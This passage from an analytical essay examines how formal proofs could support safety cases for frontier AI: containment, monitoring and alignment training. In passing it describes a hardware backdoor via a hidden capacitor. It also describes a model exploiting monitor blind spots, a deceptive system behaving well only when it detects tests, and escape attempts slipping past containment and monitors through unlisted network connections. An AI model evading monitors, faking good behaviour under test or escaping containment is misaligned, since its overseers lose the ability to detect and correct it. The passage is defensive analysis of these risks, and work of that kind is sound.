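| The theory | The axioms contradict each other, so the checker would accept a proof of anything |
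| The definitions | D is the distance from the robot's wheels, but its arm sticks out in front |
| The fit between the model and the deployed system | Somebody spills oil and the robot slides two metres in a second |

The kernel bugs of 2026 are examples of the first risk. The second risk is the same for everyone who uses the theory, and new proofs don't increase it.

People have to judge the third by comparing the formal definition of safety with what they want, and the fourth by comparing the world model with the real machine. Engineers face this last problem with every installation, and an attacker may be looking for the difference. Mathematicians don't face it because, as Kang and Kim put it, the Riemann zeta function "is not deployed anywhere". Kang and Kim argue that a valid proof could not have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face in July 2026 if the proof had assumed that the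 package registry only fetched packages, because the real registry could also send requests to other servers.

Hardware can behave differently from the model a proof assumes, in ways that are hard to detect. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor, and nothing in the software reveals this. They propose hardware with its own proofs, made in protected factories and fitted with sensors that erase secret keys if anyone tampers with it. That would make such attacks harder, but the proofs would still depend on a model of how the hardware and sensors behave.

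Dickson points out that even if a proof about a DNA machine is valid, a customer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of her is the one in the proof. If she uses a chatbot over the internet, she can't inspect the machine running it at all. A proof of inference could show which weights produced a reply, but not what else is connected to the developer's server. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems will need intensive and continuous inspections.

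Planning for verification from the start helps. Kang and Kim recommend building a system so that its safety is proved before anyone deploys it, and Omohundro makes the same point in reply to Dickson.

### The evidence that developers use now

Developers of the largest AI models are not close to a proof of this kind. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI asks for arguments based on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training is supposed to make a model unwilling to do harm. Containment is supposed to stop it from reaching anything important if it tries, and monitoring is supposed to let people notice and intervene. Outsiders who can't see the systems have to take much of the evidence for all three on trust.

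Checked proofs could replace more testimony in the argument from containment than in the other safety arguments. Part of it concerns ordinary software, such as the program that decides which network requests may leave a test environment. A specification could allow data to go only to addresses on a published list, and the developer could supply the program along with a proof that it complies. An auditor could then check the proof instead of relying on the engineers' description of their design. She would still have to inspect the machines to find out whether they run that program and whether data can leave by another route.

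The argument from monitoring rests on two claims that need different evidence. The first is that everything the model does reaches the monitor. This is again a claim about software, and a proof could support it for the routes the designers have listed. The developer could also publish a hash of each day's log so that an auditor could later detect changes to it. The second claim is that the monitor recognises harmful actions. This usually requires judgement, often by another AI model, and the evidence is a detection rate measured on examples. That rate is an average, so a model that has learned what the monitor misses may do much more damage than the rate suggests.

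Proofs can contribute least to the argument from alignment training. A proof of inference could confirm that the published test answers came from the model, although such proofs still take a lot of computation for large models. Readers would not have to trust the developer's report of the answers, but they would still have to decide whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system might detect features that occur only in tests and behave well only when it finds them. The conclusion that the system is safe could then be wrong even if every published answer were genuine.

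A safety case also needs an estimate of how likely its arguments are to fail together. Suppose containment fails in 1% of a model's attempts to escape, and monitoring misses 1% of attempts. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply failure rates this way for redundant parts, such as a car's camera and radar. But an overlooked network connection that lets a model out may also bypass the monitor. In the worst case, containment and monitoring always fail together, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. A proof that all traffic on the listed connections passes through the monitor removes this shared weakness for those connections, but people still have to search the real network for connections missing from the list.
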